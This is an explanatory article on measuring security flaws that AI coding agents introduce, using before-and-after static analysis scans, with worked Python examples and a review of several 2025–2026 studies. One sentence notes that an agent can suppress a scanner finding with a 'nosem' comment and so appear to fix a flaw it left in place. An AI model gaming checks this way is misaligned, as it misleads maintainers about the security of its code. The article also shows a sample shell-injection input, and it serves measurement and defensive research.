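# Attributing new vulnerabilities to AI coding agents with static analysis

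## What static analyzers report and what counts as a new vulnerability

AI coding agents use a large language model to read a software project, edit its files, run commands and return a change meant to do some job, such as fixing a bug. Some of these changes contain security flaws. Researchers commonly estimate how often this happens using static analyzers, which are programs that inspect source code without running it and report suspected problems. In a procedure called differential scanning, they run an analyzer on the project as it was before the agent's change (the baseline commit), run it again on the changed version, and count the new reports. This takes little effort, but the meaning of the count depends on how the analyzers work.

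The analysis examines the agent diff, the set of lines and files that an agent adds, changes or deletes. The diff can be a commit (a recorded change in the version-control system Git), a pull request (a proposal to merge commits that a project's maintainers can discuss and refuse), or a benchmark patch. SWE-bench, for example, is a collection of real GitHub issues from Python projects, each paired with the pull request that resolved it. The agent gets the issue and has to write its own fix. A benchmark patch is the agent's raw output, but a commit in a public repository is harder to attribute because people and agents often work on the same code.

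Researchers scan these diffs because there are too many to read. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) used SWE-bench to compare patches by language models and agents with the developers' own fixes. Their largest comparison covers more than 20,000 issues, and they judged manual analysis at that scale infeasible. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, scanned 302,579 commits from public repositories that carry traces of five coding assistants, including GitHub Copilot, Claude and Cursor. At ten minutes a commit, reading them once would take one reviewer about 25 working years. Even a single diff can be too long to read. Sajadi and colleagues found that the agent OpenHands had produced a diff of over 500,000 lines for one ticket in the web framework Django. An analyzer also applies the same rules to both versions of the code, which matters when the result is a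 difference between two scans.

### One function under three analyzers

The analyzers discussed most below are Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL. A short Python function shows how they differ. It is a slightly modified version of an example on GitHub's CodeQL documentation page *Unsafe shell command constructed from library input*.

```python
import subprocess

def download(path):
    subprocess.run("wget " + path, shell=True)
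```

The function joins its argument to the name of a download program, wget, and `shell=True` passes the whole string to the operating system's shell. A semicolon separates commands in a shell, so with GitHub's sample attack input, `http://example.org; cat /etc/passwd`, the shell fetches a web page and then prints the machine's list of user accounts. The recommended rewrite, `subprocess.run(["wget", path])`, passes the argument as a separate list item, and no shell interprets it.

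Bandit is the simplest of the three. It handles only Python, parsing each file into a syntax tree (a tree whose nodes are the calls, names and strings in the code) and running small plugins on the nodes. The plugin that matters most here, B602, looks for calls to any of five functions in Python's `subprocess` module with the shell switched on. In Bandit's source code, such a call gets low severity and a message that it seems safe if its first argument is a literal string, and high severity otherwise. The plugin doesn't check where data comes from or whether anything has made it safe, so a variable that the previous line set to a constant and an argument that the programmer has correctly escaped both get the same high severity as a field from a web form.

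Two neighbouring plugins complicate the count. One reports any `subprocess` call that doesn't use a shell, and the other reports any program name without a full path, both at low severity. The safe rewrite of `download` triggers both, while the dangerous version triggers only B602. A count of Bandit findings that ignores severity would therefore rate the safe version as worse, and an agent that made this repair would appear to have introduced two new findings.

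Semgrep matches code against patterns that look like source code with gaps. Its rule *python.lang.security.audit.subprocess-shell-true.subprocess-shell-true* matches every `subprocess` call with `shell=True`, then excludes those whose command is a literal string. It reports `download` once and does not report the rewrite. The rule's metadata links to Bandit's B602 as the source rule, so when both tools flag this line, the second flag adds very little evidence.

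Semgrep can also do taint analysis, which traces whether untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation without being made safe on the way. A taint rule must list sources, where untrusted data enters, and sinks, the operations that data must not reach. It can also list sanitizers, the functions that clean the data. In `download` the sink is obvious, but nothing in the function body is a source unless the rule lists parameters as sources. The untrusted text may well enter in another function, such as a web handler. The free version of Semgrep analyzes each function separately, so tracing the text from there into `download` requires the paid version.

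GitHub's CodeQL converts source files into a database that analysts can query. *About CodeQL* describes this database as a set of relational tables holding the program's expressions, statements and data flow. A query can follow data inside one function (local flow) or across function calls and object properties (global flow). Following only exact values would lose track of `path` in `download`, since `"wget " + path` is a new string. Taint tracking also follows values derived from untrusted data. In an example from GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, if `x` is untrusted and the program computes `y = x + 1`, then `y` is untrusted too.

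Two CodeQL queries can report `download`, under different conditions. The one in the default suite, GitHub's *Uncontrolled command line*, reports a command only when user input reaches it. If `download` is scanned alone, the query finds nothing because there is no such input. If a web handler elsewhere in the project passes a form field to `download`, the query can report the whole path from the field to the shell. The other query, which comes with the wget example, treats the parameters of a library's public functions as sources, so it can report `download` even if nothing calls it yet. GitHub rates this query's precision as medium, compared with high for the default query, and includes it only in the extended suites. Whether CodeQL reports this line may therefore depend on which suite is configured.

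Both queries depend on someone having modelled the code in advance. For the library-input query, GitHub's *Module UnsafeShellCommandConstruction* lists the ways of building a string that count as sinks if the string ends up in a shell, and it lists `shlex.quote`, Python's escaping function, as a sanitizer. CodeQL could therefore raise a false alarm on a project that uses its own escaping function, and it could miss a dangerous call inside a library it has no model for.

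| Version of the call | Bandit's shell rules | Semgrep's `shell=True` rule | CodeQL's library-input query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string starting with `wget`, `shell=True` | two low findings | none | none |
| `"wget " + path`, `shell=True` | one high finding | one finding | one finding, if the function is part of a library's public interface |
| `["wget", path]`, no shell | two low findings | none | none |

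### Finding, weakness, vulnerability

Every non-empty cell in that table is a finding, which is one report that a rule matched at a specific place in the code. A rule can match even when the code has no problem.

A weakness is a kind of coding flaw that can lead to a security failure. The usual labels come from a public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). For example, CWE-78, OS command injection, covers building operating-system commands from unchecked input. The middle row of the table is a fair example of CWE-78. Bandit also gives that label to its low findings in the other two rows, so a CWE number on a finding doesn't show that the weakness is there.

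A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit in the program as people use it, so the same line in `download` can be harmless in one program and a vulnerability in another. If the only caller of `download` is an installer script that passes a fixed address, nobody outside can influence the string, and the line is harmless. If the caller is a web handler that passes on whatever a visitor typed, any visitor can run commands on the server.

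An agent can therefore create a vulnerability without writing a dangerous line. If `download` has had only one harmless caller for years and an agent adds the web handler, the agent's change creates the vulnerability. Bandit's shell rules will find no new match, but CodeQL's default query may report a new path if the scan covers both functions. An agent can also write a risky call without creating a vulnerability, if no attacker can reach the call.

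Liu and colleagues describe a real case that falls between these categories. A commit by GitHub Copilot added a `subprocess` call with `shell=True` to the open-source project hysteria2, and a human developer later removed the flag. They call this "security debt" rather than an exploitable vulnerability in that version, because untrusted input might reach the command string after some later change. That description seems reasonable, but it means that their category of security issues is wider than vulnerability in the strict sense, as they acknowledge.

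Sajadi and colleagues use the word "vulnerability" for findings that remain after a person has checked each one, a step known as triage. The reviewer assumed that attacker-controlled input could reach any function containing a finding, and kept the finding if no adequate check or cleaning of that input was evident before the flagged line. The reviewer dropped findings with safe hard-coded inputs in one-off scripts and kept calls that combined `shell=True` with function arguments. By these rules, `download` is a confirmed vulnerability no matter who calls it. The assumption is defensible for library code, whose future callers are unknown, but whether attacker-controlled input can reach the code is what separates a weakness from a vulnerability, and the rules assume that it can.

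### Measuring the errors

Analyzers flag some safe code and miss some vulnerable code, so researchers need a way to express how often each error occurs. As an example with invented counts, suppose an analyzer scans 1,000 functions written by agents, and someone knows which of them are vulnerable.

| | Truly insecure | Truly secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
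| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all functions that are insecure, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of insecure functions that the analyzer flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of secure functions that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged functions that are insecure, here only 40 of 135, or about 30%. An automated count would report 135 insecure functions instead of 50, even though the analyzer classifies most secure and most insecure functions correctly.

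The low precision comes from the base rate. Secure functions are so common that a 10% error rate among them swamps the real hits. With recall *r*, specificity *s* and base rate *b*,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)).

With the same analyzer, raising the base rate to 39% increases precision to about 84%. The 39% comes from *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), which reports the share of vulnerable samples found in a manual check of 1,080 pieces of model-written code. Each piece was written for a task designed to test the model on one particular weakness. Ordinary bug fixes presumably offer far fewer opportunities to introduce such weaknesses, so precision measured on a security benchmark can't be assumed to hold for everyday commits.

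Precision is easier to measure than recall or specificity because a team only has to review the flagged items. Measuring the other two also requires examining the code that the analyzer did not flag, which is a much larger job.

All four quantities depend on knowing the truth, and the procedure whose results a study treats as true is called its oracle. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) used a different oracle for each of its three benchmarks: security tests, live exploits against a running server, and a language-model judge validated against human labels. The study avoided using static analyzers as oracles because it had fed their reports to the models as they wrote code, so grading the result with the same analyzers would have been circular. On the benchmark with the model judge, the guidance significantly raised the share of working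 programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but security as graded by the judge improved significantly in only 2 of them.

Human labels have limits too. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers checked each sample only for the weakness its task was about, so a sample they labelled secure may contain another flaw. Many studies have no separate check on the tools' findings. Of nine 2025 papers on secure code generation that Firouzi and Ghafari surveyed, eight used static analysis tools to evaluate the generated code, and four of those included no manual inspection. A study that relies on the tools alone counts false alarms like those in the table above as vulnerabilities.

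When researchers write that an agent introduced N vulnerabilities, they may have observed any of several things. For a function like `download`, a rule may have matched after the change and not before, a person may have read the code and thought an attack plausible, or somebody may have sent the malicious address and got the account list back. Some researchers hold that automated before-and-after counts are good enough when the sample is large. Others count a finding only after several tools agree on the code and a person has reviewed it. The strictest accept only a working exploit or a failed security test.

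## How a scan before and after the change assigns findings to an agent

An automated count of introduced findings depends on several decisions, so two careful teams can get different numbers from the same commit. Differential scanning has six steps.

1. Choose the baseline commit.
2. Scan the baseline and the changed version with the same analyzer, in the same release and with the same rules.
3. Match the findings: for each one in the changed version, look for the same finding in the baseline.
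4. Keep the findings that have no match.
5. Discard those outside the files, file types or lines that the study covers.
6. Establish that an agent wrote the change, and count what remains against the agent.

Matching causes most of the trouble. An analyzer reports a rule, a file, a line number and a message, and ordinary editing can change all of these except the rule. Liu and colleagues give a precise version of the procedure. For one source file, let I⁻ be the findings before the commit, I⁺ the findings after it, and D the set of lines that Git's comparison of the two versions marks as changed. A finding *i* in I⁺ matches a finding *j* in I⁻ if both have the same rule and message and sit at the same line or nearby ones. Then

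introduced = { *i* in I⁺ : no *j* in I⁻ matches *i*, and the line of *i* is in D }

fixed = { *j* in I⁻ : no *i* in I⁺ matches *j* }

The rule allows for nearby lines because inserting or deleting code moves everything below it, but it doesn't define "nearby". An introduced finding has to lie on a changed line, while a fixed one can lie anywhere in the file.

An analyzer's defaults can make it hard to keep the two scans identical. With the setting `--config auto`, Semgrep fetches rules suited to the project from an online registry, so scans run weeks apart may use different rules. By default it also skips files over a million bytes, allows each rule five seconds per file, and gives up on a file after repeated timeouts. If an agent's additions push a large file past one of these limits, every old finding in the file disappears and the comparison counts them all as fixed. An agent can also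 get credit for a fix by adding a `nosem` comment to a flagged line, which tells Semgrep not to report it but leaves the code as risky as before.

### Choosing the two versions

Liu and colleagues compare each commit with its parent, the version just before it. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) scan the version at which the pull request's branch split off from the project's main branch, then scan the proposed version. They keep the findings that appear only in the proposed version.

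The choice of baseline affects the count when an agent corrects its own mistake. Suppose a pull request has three commits: one adds a dangerous shell call, one adds tests, and one replaces the call with a safe version. Comparing each commit with its parent gives one introduced finding and one fixed finding, while comparing the whole request with the branch point gives none. Researchers can use the parent commits to study what agents write, or the branch point to study what agents submit for maintainers to accept.

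The latest version of the main branch may differ from the commit where the agent's branch began. If a maintainer fixes a flaw on the main branch after the agent's branch splits off, the flaw remains in the agent's version but not in the latest main version. Comparing those two versions would attribute to the agent a flaw that was there when it started. Semgrep's pull-request scans avoid this by using the commit where the branch diverged as the baseline.

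A merge commit has at least two parents, so a study needs a rule for which one to compare it with. *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025), which builds a dataset from Java projects, always uses the first parent. This works well on a main branch, where the first parent is the branch before the merge and the comparison shows what the merge brought in. But an agent may merge the main branch into its own working branch. The first parent is then the agent's branch, so everything other developers added to the main branch in the meantime looks like the agent's work. A study that scans commits on every branch, as Liu and colleagues do, will run into such merges.

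A rejected pull request has no merged version to scan. In *The Quiet Contributions*, Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) studied 4,762 agent pull requests that maintainers closed without discussion, and merged the rejected ones into local copies of the projects to see what would have resulted. Before-and-after scans are easier on benchmarks because each task comes with a fixed starting version. Sajadi and colleagues changed SWE-bench's test program to save a copy of every file a patch touched, both before and after the patch.

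### One diff, three counts

A constructed example shows how much the matching rule matters. It extends the `download` function from the previous section, which at the baseline has only its harmless caller, the installer script. An agent then makes these changes in one commit:

```diff
fetch.py
  import subprocess
+ (20 new lines: a logging helper)
  def download(path):
      subprocess.run("wget " + path, shell=True)

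tools.py renamed to archive.py, contents unchanged
  def unpack(name):
      subprocess.run("tar xf " + name, shell=True)

web.py
+ @app.post("/import")
+ def import_page():
+     download(request.form["url"])
+     subprocess.run("ls " + DATA_DIR, shell=True)

report.py
  def show_report(name):
-     if name not in REPORTS:
-         abort(404)
      return send_file("reports/" + name)
```

In `report.py`, `name` comes from the URL a visitor requests. The deleted lines accepted only names on a fixed list. Without them, a visitor can request `../` followed by a path and read files outside the reports folder.

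Suppose the analyzer has a pattern rule like Semgrep's `shell=True` rule, and taint rules that follow web input across files into shell commands and file paths. The pattern rule produces the only two findings in the baseline, for the calls in `download` and `unpack`, while the changed version has five findings in total.

Three matching rules sort these five differently. The simplest matches two findings if they have the same analysis rule, path and line number. Another replaces the line number with the text of the flagged code. Semgrep's *Findings in CI* describes a key of this kind, which combines the rule, the file path, the matching lines of code and an index that separates identical copies in one file. The last column of the table shows the results under Liu and colleagues' rule, assuming that "nearby" means within a few lines and that the study follows renamed files.

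| Finding in the changed version | Does it result from the change? | Same path and line | Same path and code text | Nearby line, then changed-line filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell call in `download`, now 20 lines lower | no | introduced | matched | filtered out |
| Shell call in the renamed `archive.py` | no | introduced | introduced | matched |
| Form field reaches the call in `download` | yes | introduced | introduced | filtered out |
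| Unchecked name reaches `send_file` | yes | introduced | introduced | filtered out |
| New shell call with `DATA_DIR` | yes | introduced | introduced | introduced |
| **Introduced** | **3** | **5** | **4** | **1** |
| **Fixed** | **0** | **2** | **1** | **1** |

None of the three methods gives the correct count of three findings introduced and none fixed. Matching by line number fails when code moves. Matching by text still works after the 20 inserted lines but fails when the file is renamed. Semgrep treats a finding as removed when its file path no longer exists, and it gives the same code a new identity under the new path. Matching by text would give the correct count in this example if it also tracked renames.

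The changed-line filter correctly drops both old findings, but it also drops the two serious ones. A taint rule reports the line where the damage happens, here the shell call and the file access, and the agent changed neither. For the form field, the agent changed a line in another file. For the deleted check, it removed two lines, and the scanner can't report a finding on them because they aren't in the new version. The one finding that passes the filter is harmless if `DATA_DIR` is a constant in the project's settings, since no attacker can influence it.

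This example was chosen to make the filter fail, but nothing in it is unusual. A looser filter could accept a taint finding if any step on its path from source to sink lies on a changed line. This would catch the finding involving the form field but still miss the one caused by the deleted check.

Moved code causes a different error. If the agent had moved `download` unchanged from `fetch.py` to a new file, `net.py`, Git would mark the lines as deleted in one file and added in the other. The old finding would have no match, so it would count as fixed. The new one would also have no match and would lie on a changed line, so it would count as introduced. The same can happen within a file if the function moves further than the matching rule allows. An agent that reorganises a project can thus be assigned many fixed and introduced findings without having changed how the program behaves.

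The comparison can also miss a vulnerability that the agent introduced. If an agent removes one shell call and writes a more dangerous one on the next line, a rule that matches findings on nearby lines may pair the new finding with the old one and report no change.

The bottom rows of the table also show why some studies prefer the net change, which is the number of findings introduced minus the number fixed. If a matching rule pairs findings one to one and filters neither side, the net change equals the total after the change minus the total before. A missed match adds one to both counts, so the difference stays the same. In the example, the line-number rule gives 5 − 2 and the text rule gives 4 − 1, and both equal 3, the correct figure. The net change can also be calculated from the two totals alone, without matching. But it hides replacements, since an agent that removes one injection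 flaw and writes another has a net change of zero.

Liu and colleagues apply the changed-line test only to introduced findings, which breaks this arithmetic. Their rule counts one finding as introduced and one as fixed, for a net change of 0. The old finding in `download` counts as fixed because its counterpart after the change is 20 lines away, too far to match, and the counterpart doesn't count as introduced because it fails the changed-line test. Each such lost match makes agents look better. This could affect the net reduction of 7,069 code smells (maintainability problems) that they report, which is a small difference between 432,748 introduced and 439,817 fixed. They also report about 1.5 times as many security findings introduced as fixed, and this bias would make that ratio too low.

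Some analyzers can do part of this comparison themselves. Semgrep's `--baseline-commit` option shows only results that are absent from a given commit, and Bandit can take an earlier report as a baseline file. SARIF, a file format for analyzer results published by the standards body OASIS, has a field called `baselineState` with the values new, unchanged, updated and absent. Under a 2018 draft quoted in OASIS's *Quasi-editorial change*, a results file could name the earlier scan that served as its baseline. If it didn't, the reader needed outside information to know which scan a "new" finding was being compared with. The field also records only the result of the comparison, so two tools can fill it in using different matching rules.

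### How often old findings pass for new ones

Researchers worked on this problem before coding agents existed. In *Tracking the Evolution of Static Code Warnings*, Li and Yang (2022) tested what they considered the best available method, an algorithm by Avgustinov and colleagues that tries four kinds of match in order. It first looks for a finding with identical details, including the line number. If that fails, it uses a Git-style diff of the two versions and accepts a finding whose position relative to the surrounding edit has moved at most three lines. Next it looks for identical code text. If all three fail, it compares hashes (short codes computed from text) of the code around each finding, which is meant to handle renamed and moved files.

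Li and Yang ran the analyzers SpotBugs and PMD on thousands of commits in four large Java projects and checked 3,451 of the algorithm's decisions by hand. Of the 1,445 findings it had labelled as new, 446 (31%) were old. The share that really were new varied widely. It was 96% for SpotBugs on the Spring Boot project but only 32% for PMD on Google's Guava library.

They traced 1,174 errors, counting findings wrongly labelled as removed as well as those wrongly labelled as new:

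| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| Renamed classes, methods or variables | 437 |
| Code that shifted position | 366 |
| Heavy edits other than renaming | 285 |
| Unstable names or line numbers in SpotBugs's reports on compiled code | 86 |

In a simple example of shifting code from Li and Yang, a test file had three similar statements on lines 201, 203 and 205, each with the same warning. A commit pushed them down to lines 205, 207 and 209. The algorithm paired the old and new warnings on line 205, although they belonged to different statements. That left two old warnings and two new ones unpaired, so it reported two fixes and two introductions when there had been none. Li and Yang's own tool, StaticTracker, avoids such mistakes by looking for the best pairing of all findings together instead of accepting the first pair that fits. It also detects renaming. On their dataset, it raised the share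 of correct labels from 64% to 90%.

These error rates come from Java code, mostly from warnings unrelated to security, so they don't transfer directly to agent studies, but the mechanism behind them does. Most old findings are easy to match. In one commit of the JClouds project, for example, 3,137 of 3,163 pairings were exact. But large projects have thousands of old findings, and a typical commit adds few. In a hypothetical project with 3,000 old findings, if a commit adds five and the matching rule fails to match only 0.5% of the old ones, 15 of the 20 findings labeled new are old. This is another form of the base-rate effect from the previous section.

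The changed-line filter would remove most of the errors caused by shifting code, since the shifted lines themselves haven't changed. It helps less with renaming, which often alters the flagged line.

Some of Hasan and colleagues' results may reflect lost matches, in which one existing weakness is counted as both fixed and newly introduced. Among rejected pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 4.69% introduced eval injection (CWE-95, running untrusted text as code) and 4.69% fixed it. Copilot's and Cursor's requests show the same pattern with other weaknesses. Hasan and colleagues checked these cases by hand and concluded that the equal percentages were probably a coincidence.

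That is harder to accept for one of their code-quality results. Among accepted Codex requests, 93.30% introduced duplicated code according to the analyzer Pylint, and 93.14% fixed it, even though about 60% of all the requests left the number of quality findings unchanged. Pylint's message for this rule lists the line ranges of the copies, so inserting a line above one copy changes the message. A comparison that includes the message would then count the old finding as fixed and the same duplication as newly introduced. They don't specify how they matched findings, so this is a guess, but it would explain the nearly equal percentages without a coincidence.

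Liu and colleagues' manual check doesn't show how often their matching fails. Two of them inspected 99 introduced issues and judged whether each was a real issue and whether the study had correctly recorded its survival in the latest version of the project. They didn't judge whether the issue was older than the commit. The closest evidence is the accuracy of the survival labels, which also depend on recognising a finding in a later version and were right 85% of the time. But the two tasks differ, because survival tracking spans months of edits and matches on the surrounding code, while the introduction rule compares adjacent versions.

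### Lines, files or the whole project

Besides matching findings, a study has to decide where a new finding must appear to be counted. Liu and colleagues count only findings on changed lines. Rabbi and colleagues scan both versions of the project and describe no such restriction. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) analyze *SWE-chat*, a dataset of logged coding sessions by open-source developers. They run Semgrep on the whole project before and after each commit and keep new findings in any file that the commit modified.

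In the constructed diff, the touched-file filter would keep both serious findings, but it would keep the one in `download` only because the agent happened to add a logging helper to `fetch.py`. If the agent had edited only `web.py`, the call in `download` would have been in an untouched file, and the filter would have dropped the finding.

Sajadi and colleagues also work with touched files, but they save and scan only those files instead of scanning everything and filtering afterwards. The analyzer therefore can't follow untrusted input through a file the patch didn't touch. They do record renamed paths so that they can compare each file with its earlier version, which handles the `archive.py` case.

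Scanning and counting across the whole project catches effects on code that the agent didn't edit, but it takes more computing time and involves more old findings that the matching rule can lose. A possible compromise comes from *ABSENTIA* (2026), a tool for finding broken access control in web applications, which has to decide which parts of a project to analyze again after a commit. For each route (an address that the application responds to), it keeps a list of the files that the route's code reaches, including files it imports. If any file on the list has changed, it analyzes the whole route again. Applied to the constructed diff, this approach would re-examine both the import page and the report page because the change could affect both, whereas the changed-line filter considers only the lines the agent typed.

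A file filter can also cause the two scans to cover different files. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) compares C and C++ programs before and after the repair of a known vulnerability. In 19 of its 20 groups, the vulnerable version is the direct parent of the repaired one. Yet the same files were scored in both versions in only nine groups, because each version's list of changed files came from its own commit. For one vulnerability in the library libiec61850, the "before" score therefore covers `control.c`, while the "after" score covers `cotp.c`, the file containing the repair. To avoid this, a study has to list the files that differ between the two versions and use that list for both scans.

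The findings also depend on which files a study includes. Liu and colleagues count only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript source files and leave out tests, documentation and configuration. Sajadi and colleagues remove scratch files only later, during manual review. Baumann and colleagues keep configuration files, and a third of the findings they count as introduced come from a single rule about GitHub Actions, the service that runs automated jobs for a project. The rule flags references to an outside component by a version tag that its owner can later redirect to other code. These references are in configuration files, so Liu and colleagues' filter would presumably exclude all of these findings.

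### Deciding that an agent wrote the commit

In public repositories, researchers have to infer who wrote a commit. Liu and colleagues rely on four kinds of trace:

- the account that pushed the commit, such as `copilot-swe-agent[bot]`
- the author's email address, such as `noreply@anthropic.com`
- the author's name, such as "Cursor Agent"
- a `Co-authored-by` line at the end of the commit message, known as a trailer.

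They searched public GitHub activity from January 2024 to March 2026 for these signs, then went through the full history of every promising repository. They found traces of 29 tools and kept the five with more than 10,000 commits each.

To test the method, two of the researchers drew 100 of the labelled commits at random. One repository had gone offline, and they confirmed the labels of the other 99 commits. Finding no errors in 99 commits puts the true error rate at no more than about 3%, at 95% confidence, so false labels should be rare. But the reviewers judged each commit from its Git metadata and message, the same evidence that the automatic rules use. The check therefore shows that the labels match that evidence, but it can't show how much of the code in a commit the tool wrote.

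The check also gives no information about agent-written commits that the rules missed, because every commit in the sample already had a label. A developer who accepts suggestions in an editor, pastes code from a chat window or deletes the trailer before committing leaves nothing for the rules to detect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their data as the visible part of AI-assisted work. Missing these commits lowers the totals, and it also skews the rates per commit unless the missed commits resemble the detected ones, which there's little reason to expect. Agents that commit under their own accounts probably work with less supervision than an editor that completes a line at a time, so the visible part may overrepresent autonomous work. The missed commits also end up in any "human" comparison group, which is one reason Liu and colleagues didn't build one.

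Even a correct label shows only that an agent was involved. A person may have rewritten half of the agent's code before committing it. If a team squashes its pull requests, combining all the commits into one, a trailer from a single commit can then label the work of several people. Labelling whole pull requests has a similar effect, and the studies by Rabbi and colleagues and by Hasan and colleagues both start from AIDev, a public dataset of more than 456,000 pull requests by five agents. If a reviewer pushes a correction to the agent's branch, a comparison with the branch point attributes that correction to the agent, as it would any mistake the reviewer introduced.

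Baumann and colleagues can see much more of this mixing. The developers they studied installed a tool from the company Entire that records each agent session and compares the agent's edits with the committed lines, so each line can be labeled as human or agent. People wrote all the committed code in 25% of sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of it in 41%, and the remaining 34% were mixed. Mixed sessions therefore make up about 45% of those in which the agent contributed committed code, though they include some in which people wrote little more than 1% of the lines. The share may be different elsewhere, because these developers are early adopters who agreed to publish their logs and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. Still, it suggests that a single label for a whole commit often covers both human and agent code.

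Line labels can wrongly credit a person with code that came from the agent. Baumann and colleagues inspected 100 cases in which a person had deleted agent code and found similar code in the final commit in eight of them, some of it barely changed. Their security analysis sorts commits by how much of the code the agent wrote and counts the new findings in each group, rather than using the labels line by line. A flaw on a line a person wrote in a mixed commit therefore counts towards the mixed group.

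Assigning each finding to the author of the flagged line would be more exact for code like the new shell call in `web.py`. For the report page, it would name the wrong author, because the original author wrote the `send_file` line behind a check that the agent later deleted.

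## The view that automated before-and-after counts are good enough at scale

Liu et al. and Rabbi et al. acknowledge that analyzers flag harmless code and that a finding may not be exploitable. They still count findings automatically, and they have good reasons to.

One reason is that an analyzer applies the same rules to the first commit and the 300,000th, whereas a human reviewer gets tired or changes their mind about what is risky. Rabbi and colleagues chose Semgrep partly because its scans are automatic and reproducible, and partly because it covers their projects' many languages, including Java, Go, PHP and Swift. Anyone with the same release and the same rules can repeat the scan.

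Automation also lets researchers study real projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) points out that laboratory studies show what models can produce, but show less about what agents do produce in projects where maintainers review the code. For example, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of Copilot's completions were vulnerable in laboratory scenarios chosen for their security relevance, so maintainers can't use that figure to predict how often ordinary agent commits will be vulnerable.

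Finally, automated counts can show trends even when individual verdicts are unreliable. Suppose the share of insecure functions rises from 5% to 10%. The hypothetical analyzer from the first section, with 80% recall and 90% specificity, would flag 13.5% of functions before the rise and 17% after. Both flagged shares are too high, and a doubling looks like an increase of about a quarter, but the direction is right. Someone who mainly wants to know whether code is becoming less secure can tolerate many false alarms, as long as the analyzer's error rates stay the same.

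### The studies and their numbers

Four studies apply this approach to agents' work in public repositories, all using Semgrep for security.

| Study | Changes scanned | Main security result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 302,579 agent-attributed commits in 6,299 repositories | 22,687 findings introduced, in 5,142 commits (1.7%); about 1.5 introduced for each one fixed |
| Rabbi and colleagues | 675 security-related agent pull requests | 853 findings introduced, in 104 requests (15.4%) |
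| Hasan and colleagues | 4,762 closed agent pull requests without discussion, Python projects only | no net change in 98.53% of requests |
| Baumann and colleagues | commits linked to logged agent sessions, in 707 repositories | per 1,000 added lines, 0.47 findings introduced where the agent wrote at least 99% of the code, 0.15 in mixed commits, 0.12 where people wrote all of it |

The two studies cover different kinds of change, which may explain why their rates, 1.7% and 15.4%, are so far apart. Rabbi and colleagues started with 33,596 agent pull requests from repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. A search for security terms such as "injection" and "bypass" narrowed these to 1,047, and a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then removed those that weren't about security. The remaining 675 often deal with input handling, credentials or shell commands, which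 give Semgrep's rules plenty to match. Liu and colleagues include every attributed commit that touches production code, and most of those presumably don't involve a shell or a database. A pull request can also contain many commits, which gives it more chances to be flagged than a single commit.

Hasan and colleagues studied "silent" pull requests, which maintainers merged or closed without any comments or review discussion, though the requests may have full descriptions. OpenAI's Codex wrote 4,557 of the 4,762 requests, and maintainers merged 95.7% of those. The 98.53% is therefore mostly a result about Codex changes that maintainers accepted without comment. Only about 70 requests changed the total, but this net count can miss requests that replaced one finding with another.

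Baumann and colleagues count findings per line and compare commits by level of agent involvement. They define "vibe coding" as work in which the agent writes at least 99% of the committed code. Vibe-coded commits introduced findings at about four times the rate of commits written entirely by people, and about three times the rate of mixed commits.

### What a larger sample can and can't correct

Liu and colleagues' 1.7% figure is based on 302,579 commits, so chance has little effect on it. If the commits were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.05 percentage points. It is probably larger, because commits from one project resemble each other and findings are often heavily clustered.

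In Rabbi and colleagues' results, a few pull requests account for much of the total. The median flagged request has three findings, and the highest has 109. Fifteen rejected Copilot requests contain at least 421 of the 853 findings, including 289 of the 306 for inefficient regular expressions (CWE-1333), text patterns that can take extremely long to process when an attacker chooses the input. Rabbi and colleagues take the high count as a sign that AI systems often write such expressions without checking their efficiency. That may be true, but nearly all the evidence comes from at most 15 requests, and a few copied or generated files might account for much of it. The 15.4% figure is a better statistic because it counts each request only once, however many findings the request has. Its margin of error is about three percentage points either way.

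Two of the studies have an earlier and a later version, which allows a rough test of how stable such results are. In the April 2026 release of their data, Baumann and colleagues found 0.76 introduced findings per 1,000 lines for vibe-coded commits and 0.08 for human-only ones, a ratio of about nine. By September, they had more than three times as many sessions, the number of repositories had grown from 205 to 707, and the ratio had fallen to about four. The developers, the agents and perhaps Semgrep's automatically selected rules had also changed, so it's hard to say why the ratio fell.

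The April figures also suggest that the vibe-coding rate was based on few lines of code. The overall rate was 0.11, close to the human-only rate. If the overall rate pools the same commits, vibe-coded commits supplied at most about 6% of the added lines, so a few bad commits could have changed their rate a lot.

Vibe-coded commits in that release also fixed more findings, 0.52 per 1,000 lines compared with 0.04 for human-only commits. Subtracting fixes from introductions gives net rates of 0.24 and 0.04, a ratio of six instead of nine. Lost matches raise the counts of both introductions and fixes, so some of the excess in vibe-coded commits may come from reshuffled code. Agents may also work more often on security-relevant files.

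In the first version of their paper, Liu and colleagues used Bandit and njsscan, a JavaScript scanner, and counted nearly twice as many security findings introduced as fixed. With Semgrep, the ratio is about 1.5. Here too, introduced findings still outnumbered fixed ones after a substantial change of tools. Automated counts are best suited to this kind of result.

A larger sample makes a count more precise, but it doesn't correct a bad rule, because the same error recurs throughout the data. Kraishan searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for text patterns linked to eight types of weakness, rather than comparing two scans. An early pattern for path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder, also matched relative import paths, which are common in ordinary JavaScript. This inflated the count for that weakness about 150-fold. Kraishan corrected the pattern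 during development and tested the whole set of patterns on patches with planted defects.

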